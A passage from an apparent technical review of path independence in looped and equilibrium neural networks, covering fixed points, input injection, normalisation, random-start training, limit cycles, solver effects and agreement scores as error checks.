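Labovich asks which network architectures can have useful fixed points and names three requirements. The fixed points must be *locally attractive*, so that nearby states converge to them. They must be *input-dependent*, since a network that gives every problem the same stable answer is useless. The third requirement, which Labovich calls *geometry*, is that the parameter settings that satisfy the first two should form a broad region, so that training can find one without very careful tuning.

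Without input injection, the first two requirements conflict. As described earlier, the fixed points are almost always isolated and do not move with the input, and the input's influence fades as the iteration nears an attracting fixed point. The fixed points are isolated because the equation f(z) − z = 0 has as many components as unknowns and, for almost all parameter values, the Jacobian of f at a fixed point has no eigenvalue equal to 1. Non-attracting fixed points do not resolve this conflict. If the spectral radius, the size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue, is above 1, the iteration will almost never reach the point. If it is exactly 1, convergence is slow and the gradients used in training may explode.

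With input injection, a network can forget its starting state and still respond to the problem. Near an attracting fixed point, let A be the derivative of the step with respect to the state and B its derivative with respect to the input. Labovich proves that the end state's sensitivity to the input approaches (I − A)⁻¹B, which need not be zero, while its sensitivity to the starting state shrinks to zero. In the system (z + x)/2, where z is the state and x is the input, both A and B are 1/2, so the input's influence approaches (1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1 while the starting state's shrinks to zero. The result holds only near that fixed point, so other attractors may still exist.

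Outer normalisation, which rescales the state at the end of each layer's update, makes attracting fixed points easier to obtain because its derivative is a factor in the Jacobian and can bring the spectral radius below 1. In Sudoku networks, Labovich found that the average spectral radius was between 0.89 and 0.97 wherever the state converged. Removing the normalisation factor from the calculation at the same states raised it to between about 4 and 2,130. Long runs matter because convergence can be slow even when the radius is below 1. At a radius of 0.96, about 29% of a disturbance in the slowest direction near the fixed point remains after 30 steps, the most used in training, but only about a billionth remains after the 500 used in testing.

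The experiments used one-layer transformers, each with one of four types of normalisation, at several learning rates and with ten training runs per setting. The Sudoku networks were trained on puzzles that a conventional solver could solve with fewer than 38 backtracks, and tested on puzzles that needed more. The prefix-sum networks were trained on 32-bit inputs and tested on 512-bit inputs. The table gives the percentage of hard problems that networks with the best setting in each group solved completely.

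| Network | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, no input injection | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Looped, injection, no outer normalisation | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
| Looped, injection and outer normalisation | 41.3 | 34.7 | 99.9 |
| 15 different layers, not looped | 40.5 | 0.2 | not reported |

The prefix-sum results fit the theory particularly well. Without injection, one setting reached 95% on new 32-bit strings, but all twelve scored 0% on 512-bit strings. Labovich argues that this happens because the fixed points change with the size of the state, so learning to choose among those for 32 bits teaches a network nothing about those for 512.

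A closer comparison uses two groups of networks with the same learning rate and the same placement of injection. On 32-bit strings, the group without outer normalisation averaged 98.9% and the group with it averaged 99.0%. On 512-bit strings, they averaged 0.0% and 98.8%. Fitting the training distribution was therefore not enough for accuracy on longer strings, and outer normalisation, which the theory associates with stability, accounted for almost all of the gap. But Labovich measured convergence only on Sudoku, so it is an inference that the networks failed on longer strings because of unstable fixed points.

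The Sudoku measurements give less support to a simple link between convergence and accuracy. Labovich checked convergence on five easier puzzles. The single-layer networks with the best result in the table solved about a third of the hard puzzles but converged on only two of those five. Another configuration converged on all five but solved only 21% of the hard puzzles, and a third converged on four but solved none of the hard ones. Five puzzles is a small sample, and hard accuracy was measured on different puzzles. Still, these results agree with Labovich's conclusion that the three requirements are necessary but not sufficient. Labovich also didn't compare end states from different starting points, so the experiments support the value of stable, input-dependent fixed points more directly than the value of path independence.

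### Does a unique end state limit what a network can compute?

If guaranteeing a unique end state made a network less capable, path independence could reduce accuracy. Anil and colleagues left open whether the guarantee limits networks in this way. Liu and colleagues answer part of the question by describing exactly which functions a well-behaved contracting step can compute.

Liu and colleagues call a step *regular* if it meets two conditions. First, for any fixed state, the new state changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and this limit grows at most linearly with the size of the state. Second, for any fixed input x, the step shrinks distances between states by a factor μ(x) below 1, which varies continuously with x. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a regular step has exactly one fixed point for each input. They prove that, on a bounded set of inputs, these fixed points can represent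 exactly the *locally Lipschitz* functions, meaning those whose slope is bounded around each input but may grow without limit as the inputs approach a point outside the set.

Their example is the function 1/x for x between 0 and 1, which becomes infinitely steep near zero. The step

z → z − η(xz − 1)

involves no division, yet its only fixed point is 1/x. Each iteration multiplies the error by 1 − ηx. With η = 0.5, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 10 iterations at x = 1 and 1,379 at x = 0.01. The step is equally simple for both inputs, and the harder one needs more iterations.

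The example also shows that each input can have a unique end state without a global limit on how fast the end state changes with the input. The shrinking factor is always below 1, but it approaches 1 as x approaches zero. Suppose a designer instead required the same factor c < 1 for every input, and the step changed by at most K per unit change in the input. By the argument used for the residual, the end state could then change by at most K/(1 − c) per unit change in the input, which rules out functions like 1/x. Liu and colleagues warn that many existing architectures impose a global limit of this kind on the end state. This makes them more robust but reduces what they can compute.

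In a fluid-flow experiment, a network was trained without enforcing regularity, and its output's sensitivity to small changes in the input was estimated. The estimated sensitivity rose from 23 after one iteration to about 367 after 50, while the error fell. This supports the idea that repeating a simple step can build a complicated function. However, the runs all started from zero, so they did not test path independence.

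For prefix sums or Sudoku grids of a fixed size, the theorem applies to every target function, because there are finitely many inputs and every function on a finite set is Lipschitz. But it proves only that a suitable step exists, not that the step would fit in a small transformer block or that training would find it. It also applies only to problems with one target answer per input. Liu and colleagues exclude linear programs whose solution is not unique. A maze with two equally short routes raises the same difficulty. A path independent network that settles on a fixed point can return only one of the routes, while a network with two attractors could reach either, depending on where it started.

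## Evidence across trained networks: correlations and interventions

To test the Path Independence Hypothesis, Anil and colleagues trained many networks under different settings and checked whether those with higher AA scores solved more of the harder problems. They then retrained some networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell with it.

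### The prefix-sum networks

The prefix-sum networks all had weight tying and input injection, and each trained for 30,000 steps. They fell into groups according to their solver, which was either plain iteration or Anderson's method, and their way of computing gradients. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards through every iteration of the run. Implicit gradients use only the fixed point. Differentiating z* = f(x, z*) with respect to the parameters w gives

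dz*/dw = (I − A)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w,

where A is the derivative of the step with respect to the state at z*. The starting state does not appear in this formula, so training with it already assumes that only the end state matters. Anil and colleagues found that implicit gradients improved both path independence and accuracy.

Each group had 12 networks, one for each combination of two training depths (6 or 32 iterations), three learning rates, and weight normalisation on or off. With weight normalisation, a network learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately, which can stabilise the training of equilibrium models. The paper's main text lists learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, but its appendix lists values ten times smaller.

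The main comparison used the 512-iteration runs described earlier, with 300 strings at each of five lengths: 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bits. Every network ran with Anderson's method, including those trained with plain iteration. Anil and colleagues plotted each network's average accuracy against its average AA score and found a strong correlation. They used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is as long as the step from 50% to 78%. This makes differences between nearly perfect networks easy to see, but a straight trend line on such a plot would be curved in ordinary percentages.

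They also tracked 12 networks at each iteration, using plain iteration on strings of 16 to 128 bits. The path independent networks got more bits right the longer they ran, while the path dependent networks got worse past their training depth. This experiment is closer to the wording of the hypothesis because it shows how each network responds to more iterations. It also avoids a weakness of the 512-iteration test, in which a network trained with plain iteration might fail because Anderson's method doesn't suit it.

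With only their training number of iterations, all the networks did very badly on strings longer than 32 bits, whatever their AA score. With the larger number of iterations, the correlation between AA score and accuracy was much clearer and held at every length, including the training length. Running for longer reduced accuracy in some networks with low scores, but not in path independent networks. Because each length was plotted separately, the correlation can't be an artefact of averaging across lengths, in which a network's score falls at one length and its accuracy at another.

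### The maze networks

For mazes, Anil and colleagues varied the training depth (8 or 32 iterations), weight normalisation, the gradient method and the solver (plain iteration or Broyden's method). They tested each network on 500 mazes of 13 by 13 and 500 of 25 by 25, all larger than the training mazes. Most networks ran for up to 100 iterations on the smaller mazes and 400 on the larger ones. AA score and accuracy were again strongly correlated. In a separate test on mazes as large as 59 by 59, with up to 800 iterations, equilibrium models did far better than networks with 32 different layers.

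Two details make the maze correlation harder to interpret. The shallow networks were most accurate after 11 to 18 iterations, and Anil and colleagues reported these networks' results at that point. After so few iterations, a low AA score may only mean that the state has not settled. Also, networks with implicit gradients trained for 150 epochs in the ordinary way and then for another 100 with implicit gradients, while the other weight-tied networks stopped at 150. If the networks that trained longer had higher scores and higher accuracy, the additional training could explain both.

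### Blurred digits, matrix inversion and edge copying

Anil and colleagues looked for the same correlation on three quite different tasks. In the first, they trained fully connected equilibrium models to classify handwritten digits at the four lightest of eight levels of blur, then tested them on all eight. Models with higher AA scores were more accurate. The models' error rates on the four training levels already ranged from 1% to 5%, so some were better classifiers before being tested on harder images.

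The matrix task is to invert a matrix, whose size the paper gives as 10 by 10 in the main text and 20 by 20 in the appendix. Difficulty depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and the test matrices had higher condition numbers than the training ones. The networks differed in solver, gradient method, learning rate, learning rate schedule and use of layer normalisation. Networks with low AA scores made larger errors. This task is the most similar to the gradient descent analogy.

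In edge copying, the network receives a graph with features on its edges and must output those features. It is trained on small graphs and tested on larger ones. Anil and colleagues varied the solver, gradient method, learning rate and layer normalisation, and trained each configuration twice with different random seeds. Networks with low path-independence scores again had larger errors.

This result is odd if path independence helps by letting networks make better use of extra iterations. Each edge's output depends only on that edge's own features, so information doesn't have to travel further in a larger graph, and there is no clear reason to need more iterations. A simpler explanation is that networks with an unstable iteration do badly on unfamiliar inputs in general, including those that need no extra computation.

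### What the correlations leave open

Anil and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations can't establish a cause, because some other factor might produce both high scores and high accuracy. Training quality is the most obvious candidate, since a badly chosen learning rate could leave a network with both unstable states and wrong answers.

Suppose six well-trained networks have AA scores near 0.99 and accuracies near 95%, and six badly trained ones have scores near 0.5 and accuracies near 60%. The correlation across all twelve would be very strong, even if the score couldn't rank the networks by accuracy within either group. The hypothesis covers only networks that fit their training data, so a stricter test would exclude the others and check whether the score still predicts accuracy. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this when they compared networks that differed only in their random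 seed. They found a weak positive correlation in two groups of networks and a negative correlation in a third.

Anil and colleagues also measured the score and the accuracy on the same inputs, so their study tested whether the two correlate on the same mixture of problems, not whether a score from 32-bit strings predicts accuracy on 256-bit ones. Some of the correlation is built into the measurement, because both depend on the same run from the usual start. If that run diverges on a 256-bit string, its answer will probably be wrong and its end state will probably not match those of the restarts. The score can still be useful, since a tester can compute it on hard inputs without knowing the answers.

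### Three changes to training

To get better evidence of causation, Anil and colleagues retrained the 12 prefix-sum networks that used plain iteration and backpropagation with their original settings, making one change at a time.

The first change was to the starting state. In each training pass, every example had a 50% chance of starting from zeros and otherwise started from standard Gaussian noise. Training still included zero starts because the networks would start from zeros in testing.

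The second was random depth. The number of iterations in each pass was drawn uniformly from 3 to 63 for six of the networks and from 32 to 64 for the other six. Like Bansal and colleagues' training method, this penalises networks that rely on stopping at a particular iteration.

The third change was meant to reduce path independence. For each training example, the network ran from three random starts, giving end states z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the training loss gained the penalty

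P = (1/6) Σ zᵢ · zⱼ,

where the sum covers the six ordered pairs with i ≠ j. End states that point in the same direction have positive dot products, so the penalty pushes them apart.

Training with random starts and training with random depth both produced networks with high AA scores, given enough iterations at test time. Both also improved accuracy on 32-bit strings and longer ones, and random starts gave the best results on the longer strings. The penalty lowered both the score and the accuracy, and the penalised networks fell on the same trend line as the others. The networks trained with random starts began from Gaussian noise, while the AA score starts them from end states reached on other inputs, so their high scores don't just reflect familiarity with the starting points used in the test.

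### Shallow networks that succeed when they run for longer

Half of the networks with random starts ran for only six iterations during training. Some of these had low AA scores until they ran for longer, and their accuracy improved in the same way. They did badly even on 32-bit strings when they stopped at six iterations, but after much longer runs they reached perfect accuracy on 32-bit strings and nearly perfect accuracy on longer ones, especially at 64 bits.

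A simple model suggests how this could happen. Suppose six iterations are too few to solve the problem, but the network learns to halve its distance from the correct state in six iterations, wherever it starts. The next six iterations then start from the resulting state and halve the distance again, so after 60 iterations less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. Training that always starts from zeros doesn't encourage this, because it only requires progress along one path.

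This result is the study's best evidence that path independence can help a network use more iterations, because the same trained network fails with few iterations and succeeds with many. It also shows that path independence doesn't require convergence during training, since these networks never converged then. However, the simple model assumes that if a network makes progress from Gaussian noise, it will also make progress from the states it reaches after six iterations, which training does not guarantee.

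### Other ways the changes could affect accuracy

All three changes alter more than path independence. Random depth raises the average number of training iterations from 19 in the original 12 networks to about 40. It also trains a network to be correct at many different stopping times, which is close to the ability the experiment measures. Accuracy might improve for that reason even if agreement between starts played no part.

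An appendix to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) gives conditions under which random depth makes states agree. Let H_k be the state after k iterations and L_k the loss at that point. The appendix assumes that every input has a target state Z* such that

L_k ≥ (μ/2) ‖H_k − Z*‖²

for some positive constant μ. If the loss averaged over the training depths is ε, the mean squared distance from Z* is at most 2ε/μ. It follows that two states at randomly chosen depths have a mean squared distance of at most 4ε/μ, so a low loss forces the states to be close together. The paper calls the assumption intentionally strong, because many different states can usually give the same low loss. The argument also covers only agreement over time in runs from one start, which isn't enough for path independence, as the tanh network showed.

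Experiments in 2026 support the idea that random depth can work through other mechanisms. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers, drawing the number of iterations from six distributions. In one architecture, random depth preserved accuracy at depths far beyond those used in training, even though the states continued to drift. In another, which normalised the state after each update, the states ended in a more compact set of attractors, but training was unstable and some networks never learned to add. Random depth can also help on familiar problems. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped transformers trained with a varying number of iterations learned to handle longer chains of reasoning steps than those trained with a fixed number.

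Yang and colleagues also tried to make networks stable more directly, by combining random depth with a penalty on the spectral radius of the step's Jacobian. They estimated the radius by multiplying a trial vector by the Jacobian once. Their addition network then settled on a fixed point and stayed 100% accurate however long it ran. This is good evidence that promoting stability can help a network run for longer. But the penalty acts on local stability, so it doesn't rule out other attractors for the same input.

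Random starts could help just by adding noise to training, which often makes networks more robust. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) report slight evidence against this in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. In their preliminary experiments with looped language models, adding noise after every iteration didn't help. But adding noise at every iteration is different from adding it to the starting state, and language models are very different from prefix-sum networks. A proper control would add a similar amount of noise to prefix-sum networks without rewarding independence from the starting state.

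When training uses random starts, the loss rewards correct answers from every start, and answers that are all correct also agree. The experiment therefore shows that training for correctness from many starts improves accuracy on harder problems, but it can't show whether agreement would help if the loss didn't also reward correctness.

The penalty targets agreement most directly, but unless normalisation fixes the length of the end states, it rewards large states as well as different ones. If three end states have length R and are spaced 120 degrees apart, every dot product is −R²/2, so P falls without limit as R grows. Very large states could damage training on their own. A penalty on cosines would have avoided this problem.

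However, the penalty applied only to runs from random noise, while the ordinary loss still came from runs that started at zero. A network could in principle have satisfied both by reaching the correct answer from zero and different end states from noise, but accuracy from zero still fell. This suggests that training could not easily reduce agreement between starts without also reducing accuracy, although the growth of the states could also explain the drop.

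Anil and colleagues treat the shared trend line as support for their hypothesis. One would expect such a line if path independence caused the accuracy, but also if both depended on the overall quality of training, because anything that improved or damaged the network would then move it along the same line. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing networks with equal accuracy on 32-bit strings but different AA scores.

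Such a comparison would need several seeds per setting, but the prefix-sum study had only one network for each. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on the same 32-bit strings, changing only the seed. All four were perfect at 32 bits. Two also solved at least 96% of 128-bit strings, while the other two didn't solve any 64-bit strings. Averaging over 12 networks reduces the influence of luck in Anil and colleagues' experiments, but a change in any single network is weak evidence.

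### Later work with random starts

Random starts are now common in networks that repeat a step, including Sudoku solvers and looped language models. Geiping and colleagues used them for Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, and cited the 2022 results as a reason. They trained Huginn with Gaussian starting states and a random number of iterations, 32 on average. They could do only one large training run, so there is no matching model with a fixed start. In smaller experiments, they also gave the repeated block the current iteration number as an input. They report that this interacted badly with path independence and that the resulting models could not make use of more iterations than in training. A network that receives the iteration number can rely on stopping at a particular step.

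A controlled comparison of starting states came in 2026. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained looped language models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. One model started each run from an encoding of the input and another from Gaussian noise, and both had input injection and ran for eight iterations. The random start raised scores by more than one point on two of ten benchmarks and lowered them by more than one point on four:

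| Benchmark | Start from the input (%) | Random start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 37.60 | 40.94 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.51 | 60.73 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 49.79 | 48.50 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 29.20 | 27.40 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 34.15 | 32.32 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 47.35 | 45.24 |

Some of these differences are tiny in absolute terms. On HumanEval+, the model with random starts solved three fewer of the 164 problems. Huang, Shi and colleagues have not yet repeated the comparison with other seeds. They conclude that random starts are unnecessary for looped language models, but they note that they measured neither path independence nor performance beyond the training depth. The 2022 experiments found gains when networks ran for much longer than in training, so the new result is not a failed replication of them. It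 shows that random starts don't reliably improve a language model that always runs for the same number of iterations.

The kind of randomness may also matter. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) tested Gaussian starting states in Mamba-2, a family of language models that update their state once per token of text instead of repeatedly processing one input. Brief extra training with these starts slightly improved how the 370-million-parameter model handled longer texts, but didn't work for the models with 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters. According to the paper, Gaussian noise may be too unlike the states these models reach, particularly the larger ones. This is only an analogy for looped networks, but they could have the same problem. Gaussian starts were sufficient for small prefix-sum networks, but a larger network might need starting states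 closer to those it encounters in use, such as end states from other inputs.

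## Single inputs: convergence, limit cycles, divergence and correctness

Anil and colleagues claim that agreement between starting points can also help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer, which can't be judged from averages over whole networks. They suggest it as a check on single predictions that needs no labels. Their evidence, from prefix sums, supports the claim, but nearly all the disagreement they found came from runs that had diverged, which a tester could often detect without any restarts.

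### Scores of right and wrong answers

Anil and colleagues ran the 12 prefix-sum networks trained with mixed starts, the most accurate group in their intervention experiments, on 300 strings each of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bits. They calculated an AA score for every string and drew separate histograms for right and wrong answers. Scores were mostly high for right answers and mostly low for wrong ones. They do not report how many exceptions there were.

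The histogram pools 12 networks and five lengths, which could make the score look more useful than it is. If every 32-bit string scored 0.99 and came out right, while every 256-bit string scored 0.40 and came out wrong, the scores for right and wrong answers would not overlap, yet they would add no information beyond the string's length. A single network that failed on most of its strings could have a similar effect. A stricter test would keep the network and the length fixed and check whether the strings with lower scores are still the ones the network gets wrong.

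### Settling, cycling and diverging

For the same group of networks, Anil and colleagues also plotted each string's AA score against the distance between the solver's last two states, which helps explain the scores. They describe three kinds of behaviour. On some strings the solver nearly reached a fixed point, and these strings almost always had high scores and mostly right answers. On others it kept circling near a fixed point, and scores and accuracy were still high. On the rest it diverged, scores were low and the answers were mostly wrong. The boundary between settling and cycling was gradual, as expected, because a slow spiral towards a fixed point looks like a small cycle if the run stops early.

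The table adds a fourth possibility, in which runs from different starts settle in different places.

| Long-run behaviour | Movement at the end of the run | AA score | Answers in the prefix-sum networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on the same fixed point | small | high | mostly right |
| Enters a small cycle | larger, but steady | high | mostly right |
| Diverges | large | low | mostly wrong |
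| Settles on different fixed points | small | low | hardly ever seen |

Anil and colleagues conclude that when a network is path independent on most inputs, its low scores on the others almost always come from divergence. A tester can look for divergence in the ordinary run by computing the residual, which takes one more iteration, and by checking whether the length of the state is growing, whereas the AA score needs at least one more complete solve.

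A single residual does not always distinguish a cycle from divergence, because the state keeps moving in both cases. The score does distinguish them, but watching the last few dozen iterations of the same run may be enough. The residual and the length of the state stay within a fixed range on a cycle and grow when the run diverges. The size of the movement relative to the state is another clue.

The score is hardest to replace when two runs settle in different places, because each run has a tiny residual and neither run alone shows that the other ended elsewhere. This rarely happened in the prefix-sum networks, where good convergence almost always came with a high score. The per-input results are therefore good evidence that the score detects divergence, but little evidence of how well it detects competing attractors.

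Some of the divergence may also come from the solver. These 12 networks were trained with plain iteration, but Anil and colleagues describe the states in this analysis as coming from a root solver, which can diverge on an input where plain iteration would have converged. Rerunning the failed strings with plain iteration would show how often this happened.

### What one run can reveal

Krishna and colleagues measured how well movement within a single run separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles to three small recurrent solvers designed to run for 16 steps. Two of the solvers use attention to pass information between cells, and the third uses a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each solver's state has two parts, and the table shows how far one of them moved in the last step, as a fraction of its length before the step.

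| Solver | Puzzles solved at step 16 | Median movement, solved puzzles | Median movement, failed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention A | 59.2% | 0.025 | 0.761 |
| Attention B | 53.1% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MLP | 74.4% | 0.018 | 0.536 |

The median movement of failed runs was 10 to 30 times that of solved runs, and measuring it required no restarts. Any per-input claim for the AA score should be compared with this kind of baseline. However, medians don't show how much the two groups overlap, so we can't use them to calculate how many mistakes a movement check would make.

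A moving state often meant that the solver had not finished. When Krishna and colleagues let the runs continue to step 512, solver A solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, and the MLP solver solved 175 of its 256. At step 16, solver A's state was moving as much on the puzzles it would solve later as on those it never solved. Movement could therefore distinguish finished runs from unfinished ones, but it couldn't predict which unfinished runs would succeed. The difficulty ratings couldn't predict this either, as the 125 puzzles solver A never solved had slightly lower ratings than the rest.

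Solver A solved 875 puzzles at some point. It kept the solution in 859 of them, and in the other 16 it lost the solution temporarily but had recovered it by step 512. For puzzles solved after step 16, the median movement in the other part of the state jumped from 0.238 to 0.878 at the step where the correct grid first appeared, then fell sharply. A movement check at that step would have flagged a correct answer as a problem.

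Unfinished runs would cause a similar problem for an AA score taken at step 16. Each puzzle was run only once, so these results concern convergence, not path independence. They don't show whether solver A could have solved some of the remaining 125 puzzles from a different start.

Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy on Sudoku is higher when residuals are smaller. Each point in their plot is an average over many puzzles at one amount of computation, from a few iterations to over a thousand. The plot therefore shows that longer runs have smaller residuals and solve more puzzles. To use the residual to check individual answers, we would also need to know whether wrong answers have larger residuals than correct ones among runs of equal length.

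### Path independence without convergence

The tanh(2z) network from earlier sections always converges but is path dependent. A network can also be path independent without converging, since every run may end in the same cycle. A network may also have a unique fixed point that its runs have not reached when they stop.

Anil and colleagues illustrate the last case with two maze networks, both trained with implicit gradients. One used the full formula given earlier. The other used phantom gradients, which approximate that formula with less computation by replacing its matrix inverse with a couple of damped steps. They ran each network on 500 mazes of the training size and 500 larger ones.

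| Network | Mazes | Iterations allowed | Residual | AA score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom gradients | 9 by 9 | 40 | 11.83 | 0.96 | 99.96% |
| Phantom gradients | 25 by 25 | 400 | 0.016 | 0.99 | 99.88% |
| Full formula | 9 by 9 | 40 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 99.99% |
| Full formula | 25 by 25 | 400 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 100% |

On the small mazes, the phantom-gradient network's state was still changing when the solver stopped, but the final states from different starting points pointed in nearly the same direction, and almost all the answers were correct. Anil and colleagues conclude that a network can become path independent without converging well in training. The residuals were much smaller on the larger mazes, but the solver could run for ten times as many iterations there, so the table does not show that the network converges more easily on large mazes.

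The residuals of 11.83 and 1.4 are hard to compare directly because a residual depends on the length of the states. If the phantom-gradient network's states are about eight times as long as the other network's, the two networks are equally well settled. Dividing each residual by the length of the state would have solved this problem.

An accuracy of 99.96% can't be the share of 500 mazes solved in a single run, because that share can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points. It must be something else, such as the share of correct pixels or an average over several runs. If 99.88% were the accuracy per cell, a 25 by 25 maze would contain 0.75 wrong cells on average, and a large share of the mazes could have an error.

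Anil and colleagues found cycles in a third maze network, trained with plain iteration and backpropagation. They ran it for up to 200 iterations with each of two solvers, plain iteration and Broyden's method. Its AA score was 0.99 with either solver, and its accuracy was 99.98% with plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method. On some mazes, both solvers converged to the same state. On many others, plain iteration entered a cycle and still gave the right answer.

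These cycles were small. The distance between points on a cycle was 0.9% of the state's length on 9 by 9 mazes, 0.49% on 13 by 13 mazes and 1.5% on 25 by 25 mazes. Such cycles can be harmless because, under the margin condition described earlier, a small enough cycle stays among states that decode to the same answer. These runs would fail a residual threshold, but the AA score correctly counts them as agreeing.

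### Points, pairs of points and loops

Knutson and colleagues studied how common cycles are and whether they affect accuracy in two published maze networks, each with 0.78 million parameters. DT-Net, from Bansal and colleagues, uses plain iteration, and PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, uses Broyden's method. Knutson and colleagues ran each network on 100 mazes of each size, discarded the first 3,000 states, and examined the shape formed by the next 400.

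Knutson and colleagues described this shape with Betti numbers, which count features of a geometric object. To turn separate states into an object, one puts a ball around each state and joins the balls that overlap. B₀ counts the separate pieces, and B₁ counts the loops that surround a hole. Both numbers depend on the size of the balls, because very small balls leave every state as a separate piece and very large ones merge all the pieces into one. They therefore count only *persistent* features, which survive over a wide range of sizes.

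If a run has settled on a fixed point, all 400 states lie almost on top of one another, so they form one piece with no loop, and [B₀, B₁] = [1, 0]. If the run alternates between two points, the states form two pieces without loops, which gives [2, 0]. For example, if the points are 1 unit apart and every state lies within 0.001 of one or the other, the two pieces stay separate for every ball radius from 0.001 up to almost 0.5. A run can also alternate between two loops while gradually moving around each, which gives [2, 2].

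The residual is close to zero at a fixed point. In a two-point cycle it stays constant at the distance between the points, and in a two-loop cycle it rises and falls around the distance between the loops. Two-point cycles are expected when a step overshoots. If each step takes a state near a fixed point to one further away on the other side, the run alternates between the sides and moves outwards until something limits its growth. The update z → −tanh(2z) from earlier does this because its slope at the fixed point 0 is −2.

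For DT-Net, Knutson and colleagues counted the following shapes among 100 mazes of each size:

| Maze size | Fixed point [1, 0] | One loop [1, 1] | Two points [2, 0] | Two loops [2, 2] | Two pieces, one loop [2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 15 | 6 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 by 19 | 0 | 6 | 88 | 5 | 1 |
| 29 by 29 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 by 39 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 by 49 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
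| 59 by 59 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

PI-Net settled on a fixed point, to within 0.01, on all 100 mazes of every size.

DT-Net was nevertheless more accurate. With 3,000 iterations it solved every standard test maze, up to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59 by 59, although it still settled on a fixed point on every 69 by 69 maze. Both networks did worse on mazes that differed from the training mazes in ways other than size. Knutson and colleagues conclude that limiting behaviour and accuracy were not correlated, and that the exact form of convergence does not seem to matter as long as the states decode to the solution.

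These results show that a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer, since DT-Net was right while it cycled and PI-Net was sometimes wrong after it settled. They cannot show whether limiting behaviour predicts errors within one network, because DT-Net made no errors on these mazes and PI-Net's limiting behaviour never varied. Testing for a correlation on single inputs would require a network that sometimes cycles, sometimes settles, and sometimes fails.

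The study also followed each maze from only one start, so it tested convergence, not path independence. DT-Net would give [2, 0] whether it reached the same two-point cycle from every start, which would make it path independent, or different cycles from different starts. An AA score for DT-Net would need the best-match comparison described earlier, because two runs on the same cycle can stop at opposite points.

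### How the solver affects the result

The difference between DT-Net and PI-Net is partly a difference in solvers. Broyden's method can stop at an unstable fixed point, so the fact that PI-Net always settled does not show that it would settle if its learned step were applied repeatedly.

The update z → −tanh(2z) shows how the same step can lead to two different end states. Its only fixed point is 0, but plain iteration from 0.5 ends in the cycle between 0.96 and −0.96. Newton's method, a root-finder closely related to Broyden's, gets from 0.5 to about 0.01 in two steps. One can even obtain the fixed point by iteration if each new state is averaged with the previous one:

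z → (z − tanh(2z))/2.

Averaging leaves the fixed point where it was but changes the slope there from −2 to −0.5, so every start now converges to 0. All runs end in the same cycle under plain iteration and at the same fixed point under averaging. A tester who used either method alone would correctly call the computation path independent, but the end state would depend on the method.

So a high score with each of two solvers does not show that the solvers agree. Anil and colleagues' third maze network scored 0.99 with both plain iteration and Broyden's method, although the two methods showed different limiting behaviour on many mazes. They say that both solvers reached limit cycles. But Broyden's method is a root-finder, and a cycle in its states is a property of the search method that need not be a cycle of the learned step.

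Even a setting within one solver can decide whether the network works at all. Let g(z) = f(x, z) − z, which is zero at a fixed point. Broyden's method repeats the update

z → z − H g(z),

where the matrix H approximates the inverse of the Jacobian of g. The method improves H as it goes along, adding a simple correction after each step based on how g has just changed. A rank limit restricts how many of these corrections H can contain. The limit saves memory, because each correction requires storing vectors as long as the state.

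According to Knutson and colleagues, the code released with PI-Net appears to have set this limit to 40. At that limit, PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze. Raising the limit to 1,000 made it highly accurate with the same parameters and mazes. Anil and colleagues had reported good results on mazes as large as 59 by 59, so they may have used a higher limit in those tests.

A tester who used the lower limit could easily have concluded that PI-Net had not learned to solve large mazes. Disagreement between starts under that limit would also be hard to interpret, because it might come from two failed searches rather than two attractors. A low AA score is more informative if it persists after the tester checks the residuals, allows more iterations and tries a second solver.

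### Judging the score as an error alarm

The simplest rule for using the AA score on single inputs is to choose a threshold and flag any answer whose score is below it. The user then rejects the flagged answers, or checks them in some other way, and keeps the rest. The rule can fail by flagging a right answer (a false alarm) or keeping a wrong one (a miss).

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose a network answers 1,000 inputs, 800 of them correctly.

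| AA score (invented data) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 700 | 40 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 70 | 20 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 20 | 30 |
| below 0.50 | 10 | 110 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the alarm flags the 170 inputs in the bottom two rows. The network answers 140 of these incorrectly, and the other 30 are false alarms. The user keeps the remaining 830 answers, of which 770 are right, so their accuracy is 92.8%, compared with 80% without the alarm. The next table compares three thresholds.

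| Alarm below (invented data) | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy on the inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 of 800 (1.3%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 790 of 880 (89.8%) |
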